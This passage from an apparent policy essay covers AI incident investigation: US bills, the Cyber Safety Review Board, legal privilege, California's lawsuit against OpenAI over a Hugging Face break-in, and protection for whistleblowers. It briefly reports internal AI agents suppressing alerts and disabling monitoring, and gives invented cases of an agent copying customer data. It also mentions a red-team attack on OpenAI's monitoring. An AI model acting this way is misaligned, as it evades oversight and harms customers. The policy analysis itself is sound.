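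Many of the proposals before Congress would add more reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would instead make reporting compulsory for companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about safety incidents, breaches of security and capabilities that could be dangerous (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Moran also joined Rep. Ted Lieu on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve how incidents are tracked and processed.

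The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would rely on licensed private auditors to assess a developer's compliance, governance and handling of catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The developer would have to report any potential hazard an auditor discovers or face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also describes industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime". ArcaMax reported that the draft would take over the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. California's legislature has passed its own bill on independent verification organisations, SB 813, which CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO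 Framework* discusses.

The proposal closest to an accident board is a bipartisan bill that appeared in November. It would create a board covering both cyber incidents and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States has already tried a review board for cyber incidents.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers had used software from SolarWinds to get into federal agencies. The board began work in February 2022, with members from government and technology companies. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, and no act of Congress had established it. Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it studied a flaw in Log4j, a piece of open-source software, instead and never fully reviewed SolarWinds.

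The board's best work came in April 2024, in a report on how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. Although Microsoft cooperated, the board wrote that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised a corporate culture that gave security investment too low a priority. The board found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got a crucial key and later realised that it had no evidence for it. Microsoft corrected the statement only months after that, following repeated questions from the board.

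So a board without subpoena power can sometimes investigate management's priorities. But Microsoft was an easy case because the victims included the US government, one of its largest customers, and refusing to cooperate would have looked terrible. A company with no federal contracts and an incident nobody had heard of would have had much less reason to answer. The Department of Homeland Security recognized this problem and asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't.

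The Cyber Safety Review Board's lack of a statutory basis turned out to matter more than its lack of subpoena power. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board's, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The NTSB was created by statute, so an administration can't close it with a memo. The board's membership was also a weakness, since some members worked for firms that competed with the ones under review. An AI board would find this hard to avoid because the few companies that build frontier models employ so many of the specialists.

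### How lawyers shape a company's review

Expecting a lawsuit can also limit what a company's internal review of a cyberattack records and who can read it. *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Daniel Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, drew on 69 interviews with people who work on responses to cyberattacks. Insurers often appointed a lawyer to direct the technical investigators. These lawyers often advised the investigators not to write down how to fix the problem, or not to produce a formal report at all, and they restricted who could see any documents that existed.

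Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court. In the United States, it can extend to a technical firm's work if a lawyer hired the firm to help give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. It doesn't cover ordinary business documents, but it is hard to tell which documents are protected. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant, which the bank already kept on retainer for much the same work. About fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant received Mandiant's report. In 2020, a federal court ruled that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report anyway and ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing.

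That ruling helped the customers, but it also gave other companies a reason to restrict their findings, because Capital One had circulated its findings to people who could use them and the court counted that against it. The safest course for the next company is to brief three executives in person and put nothing in writing. In the hospital with too many alerts, the nurse's managers might then never learn that sorting the list by risk would have put the patient's alert near the top.

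Privilege protects conversations with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A victim's lawyer can still question an engineer under oath about what they saw, but must first know that the engineer exists and what to ask. A written report would have provided that information. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike, an arrangement that often helps a company claim privilege. OpenAI still published a technical report, so lawyers' caution doesn't always prevent disclosure, but it had no obligation to publish whatever CrowdStrike told the lawyers.

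### The inquiries into OpenAI

OpenAI's openness has already had legal consequences. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that he described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem and that it had responded with transparency, including detailed technical and independent reports.

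The complaint draws on that transparency. Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Lawyers advising other developers will have noticed that he would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP. Senator Richard Blumenthal had set a deadline a week earlier in a separate letter, midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus that plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials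 together after incidents, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

These inquiries can obtain evidence that METR couldn't. If the California case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand emails about the restart and question managers under oath. But they will look for evidence of deception and nuisance, and a settlement could leave most of it unpublished. Employees still contributing to OpenAI's review of its own response also have good reason to say less now that a state is suing the company over the same events. Aviation runs both kinds of inquiry at once, but only because the law governs which evidence may pass from one to the other, and no such rule covers the OpenAI inquiries.

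### Do companies deserve a nurse's protection?

One side of this dispute holds that people will be candid only if what they say is confidential and safety findings can't be used in court. It argues that if honest writing can become evidence, people will stop writing honestly, and accidents will recur for the same reasons. The cybersecurity interviews support this more strongly than any evidence from AI does, because they describe professionals who leave out their recommendations because of legal advice.

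Opponents of protection reply that the reasons for protecting a nurse under just culture don't apply to a large AI developer. A nurse has little power, may lose her career over a slip, and knows things that nobody could learn without her. A large developer has lawyers and a communications department, and investigators can seize its records without its cooperation. Victims are also owed an explanation and often money. Protection doesn't guarantee candour. The NTSB's conclusions about TWA 800 were inadmissible in lawsuits, yet investigators still received Boeing's fuel-tank study years late.

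The case for protecting companies is that, without protection, they can have a financial incentive to hide incidents. To use invented figures, suppose an AI developer discovers that one of its agents copied data from a few customers, who haven't noticed. Reporting it will cost $20 million in compensation and lost business. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the story comes out anyway, and then it pays the same $20 million plus a $1 million fine. Keeping quiet therefore costs an average of 0.3 × $21 million, or $6.3 million, which is less than a third of the cost of reporting.

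A legislature could change that by raising the fine above about $47 million, by keeping the fine at $1 million but raising the chance of discovery above 95%, or by protecting the report so well that making it costs the company less than $6.3 million. Companies ask for only the third option, and it is the only one that takes money from victims, because part of the $20 million was their compensation. These figures leave out the extra damage to a company's reputation when a cover-up fails, which may be the strongest incentive for a well-known firm and hardly any for an obscure one.

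The same reasoning supports treating near misses differently. When nobody has been harmed, nobody loses compensation if the law keeps the report out of court. Strong protection for near-miss reports therefore has little downside, and existing laws mostly fail to collect these reports. Once somebody has been harmed, the company's claim to protection is much weaker.

### Protecting what people say but not what companies record

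A middle position protects individuals' statements to safety investigators but not the company's records or decisions, and it does not shield the company from liability. Here is how it would work in the invented case of the engineer watching thirty overnight test runs.

| Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The engineer's interview with investigators | Nobody may use it to discipline, sue or prosecute the engineer, or in a lawsuit against the company, unless the engineer lied |
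| The alert log, the rota and that night's messages | Open to courts and regulators as usual |
| The refused request for a second engineer, and emails about the launch date | Open as usual |
| The investigators' factual report | Public, and usable in court |
| The investigators' conclusions about causes | Public, but not usable in court |

The company whose files the model stole could still sue, obtain the rota and the emails, and question the engineer under oath in its own case. The only evidence it would lose is the engineer's interview with investigators and the investigators' opinions. The AI company itself would get no protection.

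US law already does something similar for hospitals. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes reports confidential when hospitals prepare them for specialised patient-safety organisations, but excludes patients' medical records and other original documents. A Florida hospital argued that the Act covered incident reports that state law required it to keep, but the state's supreme court disagreed in 2017. An AI company would surely try the same thing by labelling its awkward documents as safety analysis. A workable law has to base confidentiality on why a document was created, and exclude any document the company would have needed anyway.

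It is harder to decide how to treat executives. The executive who refused the request for a second engineer is also an individual, and an interview might be the only way to learn why. Under this scheme, that interview would be protected like anyone else's, but the email refusing the request would not be, and a court could call the executive to explain it. This seems right, since fear of prison will keep an executive as silent as fear of dismissal keeps an engineer. However, investigators may learn something about the executive's reasons that a jury never hears.

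A bigger danger is that companies will stop creating the records. If emails are open and conversations are protected, managers will talk instead of writing things down. A company that had read about Boeing's 2013 minutes on MCAS might not keep similar minutes. The law would therefore have to require companies to record some things, such as who approved each restart after a safety alert and what they knew at the time, and treat a missing record as a violation in itself.

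Nobody has tried this arrangement on an AI company, so we can only guess how it would affect candour. Aviation gives some reason for optimism, since witnesses talk to the NTSB with less protection than the middle position offers. But the NTSB can issue subpoenas, and protecting statements would probably work much less well for an investigator who can investigate only by invitation.

### Employees who report or cooperate

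Investigators often learn where to look from someone inside the company. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose dangers. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

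The protection is narrow in three respects. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably many on-call engineers. The danger they disclose must be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report a breach of the Act, but assigning one engineer to thirty test runs is not a catastrophe and, on its face, does not breach the Act. Finally, the employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

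METR isn't on that list. Whoever is right about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, employees who talk to an invited investigator rely on the company's rules about what to share, and the company decides whether they broke them. Outside access did continue. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a Redwood researcher attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. That is some evidence against the fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it doesn't show how freely employees now speak.

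European protection is broader in that the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and extends to contractors and former staff. But it still protects only people who report breaches of the law, and much of what an accident investigator wants to hear about is legal. A nurse who says the scores look stale, or an engineer who says nobody reads the alerts any more, may not be alleging that anyone broke the law.

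A legislature could close much of this gap without creating a board. It could protect any worker, including a contractor, who gives truthful information about an incident or near miss to an investigator appointed by the company or the state. It could also let someone other than the employer decide whether the worker shared too much.
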